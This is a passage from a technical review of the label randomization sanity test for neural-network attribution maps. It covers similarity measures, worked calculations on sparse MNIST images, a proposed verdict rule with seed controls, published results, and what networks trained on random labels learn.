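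Noise causes the other problem. Binder and colleagues proved that maps whose pixels are uncorrelated can have a very low SSIM, since with zero covariance the second factor shrinks to

C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

A noisy method may therefore look sensitive to the labels only because it is noisy. The value falls further when contrast is higher. For maps scaled to run from −1 to 1, the usual value of C₂ is 0.0036. If the scores in each window have a standard deviation of 0.3, the factor is 0.02. But one extreme pixel can stretch the scale so far that the other scores have a standard deviation of only 0.03, which raises the factor to 0.67 for the same kind of noise.

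Adebayo and colleagues also used a third measure, which summarizes the directions of edges in each block of 16 by 16 pixels as a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) and correlates the histograms. It too can pick up structure from the image. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomized all the weights of two image classifiers and still found HOG correlations of about 0.86 for LIME and KernelSHAP, though their rank correlations were low. Both methods score patches cut along the visible boundaries in the image, which don't change with the network. The study left out SSIM because structure from the input can keep it deceptively high. Rank correlation is the better main measure for the label test, with SSIM as a supplement on natural images.

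### Calibration against random masks

To find out what their measures return for unrelated maps, Adebayo and colleagues made maps for 50 ImageNet images and compared them with masks of random noise. They also compared pairs of noise masks. These are the averages, rounded to four decimals:

| Comparison | Rank, signed | Rank, absolute | HOG | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient and Gaussian noise | −0.0005 | 0.0003 | −0.0016 | 0.0003 |
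| Integrated gradients and Gaussian noise | 0.0008 | 0.0006 | 0.0048 | 0.0002 |
| Gradient times input and Gaussian noise | 0.0008 | 0.0010 | −0.0024 | 0.0002 |
| Two masks of uniform noise | 0.0002 | −0.0015 | 0.0780 | 0.0008 |
| Two masks of Gaussian noise | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | −0.0013 | 0.0002 |

Nearly all the values are practically zero, so any clearly positive similarity seems meaningful. But this calibration used ImageNet, while the label test used MNIST and Fashion MNIST.

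Repeating the exercise on MNIST would not account for the black background that two input-multiplied maps of the same digit share. A noise mask covers the whole image, so its ranks are unrelated to those of any map and the correlation would again be near zero. A calibration that accounts for the shared background would multiply the digit by two different noise masks and compare the products. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by pairs of random vectors in a separate experiment and concluded that the input's structure dominates the product, especially when most of the image is black.

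### A worked example with a sparse image

The size of this effect can be calculated for an idealized digit x in which a share p = 0.19 of the pixels equal 1 and the remaining q = 0.81 equal 0. This is close to MNIST, where *A Note about* puts the share of black pixels at nearly 80%. Two random gradients, u and v, replace those of two trained networks. Their entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so the gradients have nothing in common. The two maps have entries xᵢuᵢ and xᵢvᵢ.

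Start with the Pearson correlation of the absolute maps. The average of |u| is √(2/π), about 0.80, and the average of u² is 1. Both maps are zero on the black pixels, so

covariance = p · (2/π) − p² · (2/π) = pq · (2/π) = 0.098

variance = p − p² · (2/π) = 0.167

and the correlation is 0.098 / 0.167, or about 0.59. The white pixels contribute nothing to it through their individual scores, which are independent. It arises because both maps are zero in the same places and positive in the same places.

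The rank correlation is far higher. Scale the ranks to run from 0 to 1. The black pixels tie for the bottom 81% and all receive the average rank, 0.405. The white pixels take ranks spread evenly between 0.81 and 1, with a mean of 0.905. The two means are ½ apart, which gives a covariance of

pq · (½)² = 0.0385

The variance contains the same term plus the spread of the white pixels among themselves, p · p²/12, or 0.0006. The rank correlation is therefore

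ρ = 0.0385 / (0.0385 + 0.0006) ≈ 0.985

or, in general, 3q / (3q + p²). Converting scores to ranks makes the differences among white pixels almost disappear beside the gap between white and black.

When the maps keep their signs, both correlations drop to zero. Each white pixel is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently in the two maps, so the products uᵢvᵢ average zero. The same holds for the ranks, since negative pixels rank lowest, positive pixels rank highest, and the black pixels all tie at exactly the middle rank, where they add nothing to the covariance.

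Other images give other values:

| Share of black pixels | Pearson, absolute maps | Rank correlation, absolute maps | Either measure, signed maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 81% | 0.59 | 0.985 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.62 | 0.999 | 0 |

*A Note about* found the same pattern by simulation, with a rank correlation above 0.8 when half of the entries were zero in both vectors.

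On MNIST, two unrelated networks would thus produce an absolute rank correlation of 0.98 for gradient times input or integrated gradients, so this value is not evidence that the method ignores the labels. It is also not evidence that the method depends on them, because the value for identical maps is only 0.015 higher than the value for unrelated gradients.

Leaving out the black pixels helps only partly, because real digits have grey edges. In *A Note about*, the absolute maps of two random gradients multiplied by the same digit had a rank correlation of about 0.42 on the nonzero pixels, because dark grey pixels tend to score low in both maps. The correlation would be 0 if every nonzero pixel equalled 1, as in the idealized digit. Signed maps avoid the problem altogether. Another remedy is to compare only the gradient part of the maps. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating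 Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, recommend making the maps with and without the input factor to see how much of their structure comes from the input.

The result depends on how the software treats ties. Standard statistical functions average tied ranks. A custom implementation that only sorts the scores may break ties by position, which puts the black pixels in the same order in both maps. The absolute correlation then rises slightly, to 1 − p³ (0.993). The signed correlation rises from 0 to about q³ (0.53), even though the gradients are unrelated.

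It also matters whether black pixels are still zero when they reach the network. Many programs first shift the pixel values so that their average is zero. Gradient times input then gives black pixels nonzero scores, and the ties disappear. Integrated gradients with a black baseline still scores them zero.

### Three reference comparisons

The similarity between the maps of a true-label network and a permuted-label network cannot be interpreted alone, because maps can also differ between two networks trained on the same labels. In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) trained four identical convolutional networks on MNIST from different random seeds. Networks of this type were about 99% accurate. A simple classifier could identify which of two networks an explanation came from with 97 to 98% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This accuracy does not measure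 how much the explanations differed, because a small but consistent difference is enough to separate them.

*In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* compared saliency maps from networks of the same architecture that had learned to detect glaucoma from different portions of one set of eye photographs. For two of the four architectures, the median correlation of the maps was generally between 0 and 0.25. If a label randomization test on such a network gave a correlation of 0.2, the shuffled labels might have had no effect on the maps.

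A complete label test therefore needs several networks of each kind and three averages:

- TT, the similarity between two true-label networks with different starting weights. This is the seed control.
- TP, the similarity between a true-label and a permuted-label network.
- PP, the similarity between two permuted-label networks with different shuffles and different starting weights.

Adebayo and colleagues report only TP for their label test. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, used the fuller design for a different purpose, to test measures that compare the internal activations of networks. They trained five networks on true labels, five on random labels and further groups on partly random ones. A good measure should give higher similarity for networks within a group than for networks from different groups. Five networks of each kind give ten pairs for TT, ten for PP and 25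 for TP. At the training speeds that Attri and Guth report for CIFAR-10, training all ten networks would take about 36 minutes.

Seed controls can also expose a poor measure. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) compared language models that differed only in their random seed and found their corresponding layers quite dissimilar by one popular measure. In attribution research, *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) reports agreement between separately seeded networks that plan delivery routes, alongside a control with random weights.

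MNIST gives a particular reason not to reuse starting weights. Some pixels near the corners are black in every training image, so their input is always zero. In a fully connected network without weight decay, the weights attached to these pixels therefore never change during training. If a true-label and a permuted-label network start from the same weights, their gradient maps will be related in the corners for a reason unrelated to the labels.

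Each similarity should be an average over many images, with the same images used in all three comparisons. Sixt and colleagues used 200 images and reported confidence intervals. Using more images makes the average more precise for a given pair of networks, but measuring how much the results vary between pairs requires more networks.

### A rule for the verdict

The rule also uses F, the similarity that unrelated maps would have. F is 0 for signed maps and close to 0 for absolute maps of the plain gradient. For absolute maps of an input-multiplied method, F is the similarity between two products of the image and random noise, which is 0.985 in the worked example. F should not be computed by applying the attribution method to untrained networks. An edge detector returns the same map for any network, so its F would be 1, and the rule would then fail to flag the kind of method that the test is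 meant to detect.

The difference TT − F is the similarity that shuffling the labels could destroy. The share actually lost is

L = (TT − TP) / (TT − F)

1. The test is uninformative if TT − F is below 0.2. Either the maps vary too much from seed to seed, or F is so high that the measure leaves no room for a drop.
2. The method fails if TT − F is at least 0.2 and L is below a quarter. Changing the labels then makes little more difference than changing the seed.
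3. The method passes if TT − F is at least 0.2 and L is above a half.
4. If L lies between a quarter and a half, the test is again uninformative, and the researcher should report the three averages without a verdict.

The cut-offs are arbitrary, so the researcher should fix them before looking at any maps.

In an invented example, five networks of each kind give signed rank correlations of TT = 0.60, TP = 0.10 and PP = 0.30, with F = 0. The share lost is 0.50 / 0.60, or 83%, so the method passes. Had TP been 0.55, the loss would have been 8% and the method would have failed. Had TT been only 0.12, with TP still at 0.10, the test would have been uninformative despite the low TP, because two true-label networks would have agreed hardly any better.

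PP guards against a misleading pass. Suppose that each map consists of a pattern common to all networks of its kind, plus noise that differs from network to network. TT is then the share of the variance that comes from the common pattern in the true-label maps, and PP is the same share in the permuted-label maps. For Pearson correlations, and roughly for rank correlations, it follows that

TP = r · √(TT · PP)

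where r is the correlation between the two patterns. Even if the patterns are identical, TP cannot exceed √(TT · PP). In the invented case this limit is √(0.60 × 0.30) = 0.42, and the observed 0.10 is far below it, so the patterns really differ. But if PP had been 0.10 and TP 0.24, the limit would have been 0.245. L would be 60%, a pass by the rule, although the same pattern could be present in both kinds of map with more noise in the second. A result like this should count as uninformative.

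A permutation test can check whether the drop from TT to TP is larger than chance would explain. Ten networks, five of each kind, can be divided into a true-label group and a permuted-label group of five each in 252 ways. The researcher computes TT − TP for every grouping. If the actual grouping gives the largest value, the p-value is 1/252, or about 0.4%. Three networks of each kind allow 20 groupings, so the smallest possible p-value is 5%. Reaching 5% with a single true-label network requires 19 permuted-label networks.

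## Results of the test from 2018 to 2026

Few researchers have published results of the label randomization test, and most of those results are pictures. None of the main studies reports a seed control, so their data do not show how much shuffling the labels reduced the similarity between maps. The verdicts are those of the researchers, who did not all use the same standard.

### The 2018 experiment

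Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on a convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron. The convolutional network had two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters, each followed by pooling, and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. The perceptron, in which every unit connects to all units of the next layer, had hidden layers of 2,500 and 1,500 units. The researchers trained both networks on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, which each have 60,000 training images of 28 by 28 pixels in ten classes. With true labels, the convolutional network reached a test accuracy of 99.2% and the perceptron 98.7%, evidently on MNIST.

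All the networks trained on permuted labels exceeded 95% training accuracy but stayed at chance on the test images. They were large enough to fit the permuted labels, with about 5.7 million weights in the perceptron and more than a million in the convolutional network.

The ImageNet pictures the study is best known for come from the weight randomization test. For that test, the researchers downloaded a trained Inception v3 network and replaced its weights. They did not retrain any ImageNet network on permuted labels. Their one experiment with medical images, X-rays of children's bones, also randomized weights.

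The evidence from the label test consists of example maps and bar charts of rank correlations, each in an absolute and a signed version. The main example is a handwritten 0 from the MNIST test set, and an appendix adds examples for the other combinations of network and dataset. The text quotes no correlations from the charts and does not state how many images they cover. It describes the results in words, method by method:

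- **Gradient and SmoothGrad.** The maps changed substantially.
- **Grad-CAM.** The maps changed, and the highlighted regions became more disconnected. The last convolutional layer of this network has at most 14 by 14 positions, so the regions are coarse to begin with.
- **Guided backpropagation.** The maps changed visibly. However, the signed map from the permuted-label network still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a viewer could easily take it for a sensible explanation.
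- **Gradient times input and integrated gradients.** The maps changed mainly in the signs of the scores, and the outline of the digit remained clear. Adebayo and colleagues thought that an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate ones. The effect was strongest on MNIST, where the black background forces zeros into both maps, but they saw something similar on Fashion MNIST.

From both randomization tests, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. It gave no clear verdict on the input-multiplied methods, because their maps looked alike but the signed rank correlation had changed.

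The label test contributed less to the verdict on guided backpropagation than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, some methods are independent of both the model and the process that generated the data. In the weight randomization test, the guided backpropagation maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomized. The maps did change when the labels were permuted, but the researchers objected that they still looked plausible. That objection is weaker on MNIST than it would be on other datasets, because a map has only the digit to highlight. The paper's discussion of the label test describes no result for Guided Grad-CAM.

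### Integrated gradients with and without the input factor

If the outline of the digit comes from multiplying by the input, it should vanish when the multiplication is left out. Kokhlikyan and colleagues, then at Facebook AI, tested this on MNIST. They made integrated-gradients maps with and without the multiplication, and SmoothGrad versions of both. Without the multiplication, integrated gradients gives only the average gradient.

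For the network trained on randomized labels, the maps with the factor still showed the digit. The maps without it had almost no structure from the image and looked random. This supports Adebayo and colleagues' explanation for the surviving outline.

The evidence is example pictures, with no similarity scores. The version without the factor is hard to judge from pictures because its maps look like noise, and two noisy maps look different even when they come from networks trained on the same labels.

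The same study contains one of the few label tests outside image classification. It fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. It then compared the model's integrated-gradients maps, which colour each word by its score, with those of a model trained on randomized labels. The two models' maps looked quite different.

BERT represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of several hundred numbers, and integrated gradients gives each number a score. Kokhlikyan and colleagues added these scores to get one score per token, which made positive and negative scores partly cancel. Unlike an image, the numbers also have no visible outline that input-multiplied methods such as integrated gradients could preserve. They used this to explain the results of their weight randomization test on BERT, but the explanation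 applies equally to permuted labels.

Fine-tuning makes the BERT result harder to judge. If both models started from the same pretrained weights, that shared starting point should make their maps more alike. The maps still differed, which counts in favour of the method. However, the description doesn't include training accuracy on the randomized labels. A model that failed to memorize those labels would probably also have produced different maps, in which case the test would have shown little.

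Kokhlikyan and colleagues also measured the quality of the BERT maps in two ways. Infidelity measures how badly the scores predict the change in the model's output when the input changes slightly:

infidelity = average of (I·E − [S(x) − S(x − I)])²

where I is a random perturbation, E is the list of attribution scores and S is the output. Max-sensitivity measures how far the map itself can move when the input shifts by a small amount. Neither measure changed much with the randomized labels. By these measures, integrated gradients described the model trained on random labels about as well as it described the ordinary one, even though the two maps looked different.

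### Three new methods from one research group

Since 2018, several researchers have used the label test to support new attribution methods. Oren Barkan is the first author of three of the papers.

*GAM* (Barkan, Caciularu and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method related to Grad-CAM. GAM multiplies the positive part of each feature map by the positive part of its gradient at every position, whereas Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight. GAM then averages the results over the last few layers. For the label test, the researchers trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST with true labels and again with random labels. They printed each network's map of the same handwritten 1 for the class "one". The true-label network gave an adequate map and the random-label network did not, so they concluded that GAM passes. They reported no similarity score and no training accuracy for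 the random labels.

Two papers from 2023 moved the test to ImageNet. *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* extends integrated gradients to the network's internal layers. The version tested scales the input image and the activations of the last two layers up from a baseline in ten steps each, which gives 1,000 combinations. It multiplies activations by their gradients and averages the results over all combinations. *Deep Integrated Explanations* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues) treats each of the last three layers separately and averages the three resulting maps.

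Both papers trained VGG-19, a large convolutional network, on ImageNet with permuted labels until it exceeded 95% training accuracy. They then computed the rank correlation between the maps of the true-label and permuted-label networks for 50,000 images and showed the results in a box plot. Both describe the correlations as very low and conclude that the method passes the test. The paper on iterated integrated attributions also shows one pair of maps from LeNet-5 for an MNIST image of the digit 1.

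The VGG-19 tests are much stronger evidence than a test on a single MNIST digit, because they cover a whole distribution of images and photographs rarely have the large black areas that make absolute maps of MNIST digits look alike. VGG-19's memorization of its labels is also notable, since Inception v3 had only just reached 95% on random ImageNet labels. Neither 2023 paper describes the settings that made this possible, so anyone repeating the test would have to find them again.

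There are several reasons for caution about the two passes:

- The set-ups agree in every reported detail. If both papers used the same pair of networks, the second result extends the first to another method but does not replicate it.
- Without a seed control, a very low correlation could mean that the maps vary a great deal from one network to the next, as they did for some of the networks trained to detect glaucoma.
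- The maps may explain different classes. In their ImageNet experiments, Barkan and colleagues explain the class that the model predicts. If they did so in the label test as well, the two networks would agree on the class for only about one image in 1,000. Roughly 50 of the 50,000 pairs would then explain the same class, and the rest would compare, say, a map for "trombone" with a map for "vulture".
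- Each paper reports the label test only for its own method. If the researchers had also run guided backpropagation on the same two networks, readers would know whether any method fails under these conditions.

The three passes were reported by the methods' own developers, who have little reason to publish a test that their method fails. This makes them weaker evidence than three passes from an independent comparison would be.

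### An object detector

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied the test to networks that draw a box around each object in an image and name its class. They tested guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and the SmoothGrad versions of both. They examined explanations of both the object's class and the position of its box.

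The detector was SSD, a standard design, with VGG16 as its image-processing part. The dataset, Marine Debris, consists of sonar images of litter such as chains and drink cartons. The detector trained on true labels had a mean average precision of 91.69%. For this measure, the study counted a detection as correct only if its class was right and the area shared by the predicted and true boxes was at least half of the total area they covered.

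For the second detector, the researchers assigned random classes and added random noise to the box coordinates. They trained it until its mean average precision on the training set was 80%, a looser criterion than 95% training accuracy, though the two measures are not directly comparable. Adding noise also departs from the original test because it only weakens the link between images and labels that shuffling removes. Unless the noise was very large, the second detector could still learn roughly where the objects are, and a map that highlights the object would then be correct for both detectors.

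Padmanabhan and colleagues compared the maps for test images by eye. For a chain, the smoothed integrated-gradients maps of the two detectors differed substantially. For a drink carton, the random-label detector gave patches where the true-label detector gave a sharper shape. For the other detections, the maps differed only in texture and in the size of the scores. The researchers concluded that none of the four methods fails the test. Because the change varied widely between objects, they suggested running the test separately for each class.

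A method passes more easily when the comparison counts the size of the scores. In the printed examples for smoothed integrated gradients, the largest score from one detector is more than 10¹³ times the largest score from the other. Scores as small as 10⁻¹⁷ mean that the output hardly responds to the image, which can happen when a softmax probability is extremely close to 0 or 1. Two maps with the same pattern could differ this much in size and still have a rank correlation of 1.

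Guided backpropagation therefore passed the test on the detector after failing it in 2018, although its maps changed in both studies. Adebayo and colleagues objected that the changed map still looked like a plausible explanation, whereas Padmanabhan and colleagues accepted a change in features, texture or intensity as enough. The two verdicts may reflect different standards more than different behaviour. A similarity measure with a cut-off fixed in advance would have settled whether the maps changed enough to pass.

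The paper's conclusion also claims more than the experiment supports. It says that maps from EfficientDet-D0, a newer detector, pass both randomization tests, but the paper describes running the label test only on SSD.

### Shuffling only some of the labels

VXAI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence's catalogue of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a variant that Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues introduced in 2020 for graph neural networks. These networks take a graph as input, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as links, and an attribution method can score each atom. The variant randomizes only some of the training labels and measures similarity with Kendall's tau.

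Like Spearman's measure, Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the scores. It looks at every pair of items and counts whether the two lists put them in the same order. For n items without ties,

τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

where C is the number of pairs in the same order and D the number in opposite order. Suppose that two maps rank four atoms as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 2, 4, 3. Of the six pairs, five agree and one is reversed, so τ is 4/6, or 0.67. Spearman's correlation for the same lists is 0.8. The two measures should not share a cut-off.

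When only some of the labels are shuffled, the network can still learn much of the true relation between inputs and labels, so similar maps are no evidence against the method. This variant is more useful with several fractions of random labels, since it would then show whether the maps differ more from the originals as that fraction increases.

### The studies side by side

| Study | Network and data | Methods | Measure and inputs | Evidence | Verdict |
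|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2018 | Convolutional network and perceptron, MNIST and Fashion MNIST | Gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, gradient times input, integrated gradients | By eye and rank correlation, number of images not stated | Pictures and bar charts | Gradient and Grad-CAM pass, guided backpropagation fails, input-multiplied methods mixed |
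| Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2021 | Image classifier, MNIST | Integrated gradients with and without the input factor | By eye | A few pictures | Outline stays with the factor and vanishes without it |
| Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2021 | BERT, SST-2 | Integrated gradients | By eye | A few examples | Maps differ |
| Barkan and colleagues, 2021 | LeNet-5, MNIST | GAM | By eye, one digit | One pair of pictures | Pass |
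| *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions*, 2023 | VGG-19, ImageNet | Iterated integrated attributions | Rank correlation, 50,000 images | Distribution | Pass |
| Barkan and colleagues, 2023 | VGG-19, ImageNet | Deep integrated explanations | Rank correlation, 50,000 images | Distribution | Pass |
| Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2023 | SSD with VGG16, Marine Debris | Guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad versions of both | By eye, a few detections shown | Pictures | No method fails |

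Only the two VGG-19 tests use a distribution of known size, and they cover two methods that few people use. The evidence for the widely used methods comes from tests on small images, a sentiment classifier and sonar scans.

In four of the six papers, the label test also used simpler data than the weight randomization test. Adebayo and colleagues used ImageNet for the weight test and MNIST for the label test, as did Kokhlikyan and colleagues in their image experiments. For GAM, the weight test used a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, while the label test used LeNet-5 and a handwritten digit. Padmanabhan and colleagues randomized the weights of three detectors trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, but ran the label test on one detector, using sonar images.

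### Present use

Reviews still recommend the test. DFKI includes it in its 2025 catalogue and allows any suitable similarity measure, including SSIM and correlation. According to the entry, researchers have reported the test only for feature attributions, but it could work for any kind of explanation whose similarity can be measured.

In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions and advise running both randomization tests on any attribution method for images. Their summary of the published evidence has label-test results for only five methods, all from the 2018 paper. It has none for LIME, SHAP (a family of methods based on Shapley values from game theory) or RISE, which scores pixels by averaging the network's output over many random masks. It also has none for Grad-CAM, although Adebayo and colleagues did report a result for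 it.

Later papers disagree about what the 2018 experiment found. Sarpong and Commey record integrated gradients and gradient times input as passing the label test, while Kokhlikyan and colleagues cite the same experiment as reporting that integrated gradients does not respond to changes in the data or the weights. Adebayo and colleagues described a result between these two, in which the signs changed but the outline stayed. The *GAM* paper presents Grad-CAM as the exception among methods that mostly failed, but the plain gradient had passed too. For a verdict on a particular method, the original description is a better source than these later accounts, and running the test again is better still.

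Weight randomization is still the easier test because it requires no training. In 2026, *Playing the network backward* replaced the weights of its image classifiers, and Afifi's work on delivery routes used a control with random weights. Researchers rarely say why they leave out or scale down the label test, but Padmanabhan and colleagues explained that they chose the sonar images partly because training a detector on COCO would have taken too long. This reason is weak for small image classifiers, which can memorize their labels in minutes.

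## What networks learn from random labels

The label randomization test assumes that a network trained on permuted labels learns something different from one trained on true labels. This is true of the networks as a whole, since the true-label network classifies new images well and the permuted-label network performs at chance. It is less certain for individual layers, because training on random labels can leave some layers much like those of an ordinary network, and attribution methods differ in which layers they depend on.

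The researchers who examined these layers did not compute attribution maps, so any conclusions about maps drawn from their findings are inferences that still need testing.

### How the layers shape a map

Let zₖ = wₖ·x + bₖ be the input to unit k of the first layer, before its ReLU. By the chain rule, the gradient of a class score S is

∂S/∂x = Σₖ δₖwₖ, where δₖ = ∂S/∂zₖ

The input gradient is a weighted sum of the first layer's weight vectors wₖ, which are the same for every image. The coefficients δₖ depend on the image and on all the later layers. In a convolutional network, the weight vectors are small filters, and the sum contains a copy of each filter at every position in the image. The first layer therefore determines the fine texture of a gradient map, while the later layers determine where each filter appears, how strongly and with which sign.

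Grad-CAM depends mainly on the other end of the network, where it gets both its feature maps and their weights αₖ.

### A symmetry argument for the first layer

Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) proved in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* that training on random labels aligns the first layer's weights with the principal components of the data. The principal components are perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on, along which the data's coordinates are uncorrelated. In 5 by 5 pixel patches from CIFAR-10, the variance is 12.3 along the first direction and 1.45 along the second.

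The proof assumes that the inputs follow a normal distribution centred on zero and that the initial weights are equally likely to point in any direction. If the variances along the principal components all differ, the proof goes as follows.

1. Pick one principal component, say v₁, and mirror all the inputs along it by flipping the sign of that component. The mirrored inputs are exactly as likely as the originals. Since random labels have nothing to do with the inputs, every mirrored input can keep its label.
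2. Mirror the initial first-layer weights in the same way. They too are as likely as the originals.
3. The network receives its inputs only through the products w·x. Mirroring both w and x leaves these products unchanged, so the loss and the updates to all later layers are the same as before.
4. The update to each first-layer weight vector is the mirror image of the original update. The two training runs therefore stay mirror images of each other to the end.
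5. Every trained weight vector is thus exactly as likely as its mirror image. Its component along v₁ must average zero. So must the product of that component with the component along any other vⱼ, because mirroring flips the sign of the product.

The same holds for every principal component, so the trained weights average zero and their components along v₁, v₂ and so on are uncorrelated. The weights therefore have the same principal components as the data. With true labels, the argument fails at step 1 because a mirrored input might belong to a different class.

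The result doesn't depend on the later layers, the number of classes or the learning rate. It describes the average over many training runs, or a single run of an infinitely wide network. Maennel and colleagues list Adam and AdaGrad among the training algorithms the proof covers. This seems to be a mistake, because both algorithms, in their usual form, scale each weight's update separately. That treats the pixel axes differently from other directions, so the updates in step 4 are no longer mirror images.

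Alignment alone is a weak property, because random initial weights vary equally in all directions and so already have it. Training changes how widely the weights spread along each principal component. In the experiments, as the standard deviation of the data along a component increased, this spread first rose and then fell. The researchers suggest, without a formal argument, that directions with more variance produce larger updates, but that training limits the largest updates because they would overwhelm the rest of the signal.

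### The evidence from CIFAR-10

Real images do not follow a normal distribution, so Maennel and colleagues checked the result on CIFAR-10. They trained a network with 256 filters of 3 by 3 pixels and 64 fully connected units for 40 epochs, once on true labels and once on random ones. Such a filter has 27 weights, nine for each colour. They measured misalignment as

M = Σᵢ (√[(vᵢᵀΣ_w vᵢ)(vᵢᵀΣ_w⁻¹vᵢ)] − 1)

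where Σ_w is the covariance matrix of the filters. Each term is zero if vᵢ is a principal component of the filters as well as of the image patches. Throughout training, M stayed far below its value for an arbitrary set of perpendicular directions. This was so for both kinds of label, and the spread of the weights had a similar rising and falling shape in both cases. The explanation offered for the true labels is that a patch of 3 by 3 pixels is nearly independent of what the whole picture shows.

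A larger experiment used 70 residual networks trained on random labels. The principal components of their filters visibly resembled those of the image patches, although no individual filter did. Only the leading components could be measured with much precision. Estimates from two separate groups of 30 networks had a cosine similarity of 0.97 for the first component (1 would mean the same direction), but only 0.65 for the twelfth.

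For the input gradient, this suggests that maps from a true-label and a permuted-label network have a similar fine texture. This need not raise their signed rank correlation, because two weight vectors drawn independently from the same zero-mean distribution have an expected product of zero, even though they have the same covariance. A measure based on edge directions, such as HOG, might detect the shared texture.

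Absolute maps are more at risk if the first layer is fully connected, because its weights may vary more at some pixels than at others. Suppose that two unrelated gradients have normally distributed entries, with a standard deviation s of 1 at half of the pixels and 3 at the other half. For the absolute maps,

covariance = (2/π) · Var(s) = 0.64

variance = E[s²] − (2/π) · (E[s])² = 5 − 2.55 = 2.45

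and the Pearson correlation is 0.26. It reflects only which pixels have large weights. The baseline F for unrelated maps would then lie somewhat above zero even for the plain gradient. Convolutional filters do not cause this problem, since the same filter applies everywhere in the image.

### Reusing a memorizing network

Training a network on random labels can help it learn another task. Maennel and colleagues trained VGG16 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels from five classes, replaced its output layer, and continued training on 25,000 different images. The network fitted the new images faster than a fresh network did, whether their labels were true or random. Larger weights alone can speed up training, so the researchers had scaled each layer's weights back to their original size before training on the new images.

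They looked for the source of the benefit in a smaller network with one convolutional layer. They replaced the trained filters with new ones drawn at random from a normal distribution with the same covariance. The new filters gave the same advantage within measurement error, so the individual filters hardly mattered. They then built filters for three convolutional layers from the principal components of each layer's input, without any labels. After 100 updates on true labels, training accuracy was 31% with ordinary random filters and 34%, 38% and 41% with one, two and three layers built this way.

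Reusing weights trained on random labels can also slow later learning. In another run, VGG16 memorized labels from 50 random classes, with slightly larger initial weights and fewer epochs, and then learned the new task more slowly than a fresh network. Once the new task began, many units in the later layers stopped responding to almost all images, and a ReLU that outputs zero passes no gradient back. Wider layers reduced this problem. Results on ImageNet were also mixed. ResNet-18 always gained, but the researchers had not rescaled its weights, and in one set of experiments no other architecture gained.

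These results support the idea that early layers learn general statistics of the images while later layers adapt to the particular training set. Methods that depend heavily on the later layers should therefore respond more to randomized labels. The silent units are less useful for predicting how attribution maps behave, because the sharp drop occurred only when the networks began a new task, and the label randomization test does not include one.

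### Colour, texture and shape

Arpit and colleagues had already found signs that memorizing networks use patterns shared by many images. They trained a network for one epoch from each of 100 random starts and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. When they replaced the images with noise, the examples differed in difficulty no more than chance would explain. With real images and random labels, some examples were reliably easier than others, though the differences were much larger with true labels. The first-layer filters of a network trained on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images also showed some structure.

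Linear probes can show what a network trained on random labels represents. A probe leaves the network unchanged and fits a linear model that predicts a property of the image from the activations of one layer. In *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes*, Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk (2019) probed InceptionV3 networks trained on 5,640 photographs of textures in 47 categories, with true or fully random labels. They tested for 11 measures of colour, such as the share of blue pixels, and six of texture.

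For nine of the measures, including green, blue and cyan, they found no significant difference between the two networks. Seven others, among them orange, red and contrast, were clearly harder to read from the memorizing network. White was easy to read from both after only 50 epochs. The researchers report prediction errors on 376 held-out images for four measures, from an early block of the network:

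| Property | Error, true labels | Error, random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cyan pixels | 0.070 | 0.032 |
| Energy (how uniform the texture is) | 0.030 | 0.017 |
| Share of orange pixels | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Correlation between neighbouring pixels | 0.08 | 0.10 |

An untrained network gave errors between 200,000 and 2,000,000, from which Graziani and colleagues conclude that training made these properties readable. The comparison is not convincing, because errors this large mean that the regression broke down numerically. A probe that always predicted the average share of cyan pixels could not have a squared error above 1. The errors therefore don't show how much information the untrained layer held.

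Their experiment on MNIST shows most clearly how the effect of random labels depends on depth. They trained perceptrons with six hidden layers on labels that were between 0% and 100% random, then probed each layer for the area, perimeter and elongation of the digit. Probes for all three were most accurate in the first layer, where the amount of label corruption made no difference. Corruption reduced their accuracy more in deeper layers. However, finding a digit's area in the first layer does not show that the network learned it, because area is close to the sum of the pixel values and a linear probe can recover it from almost any layer that preserves the image.

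This suggests that methods using early activations start from similar features in both networks, though their attribution maps may still differ. If Grad-CAM used an early layer, for instance, the feature maps Aᵏ might be similar in both networks, but the weights αₖ would depend on how the later layers use them. A probe can detect the colour orange in a layer's activations even if the class score does not depend on it.

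### Do the deeper layers still separate the true classes?

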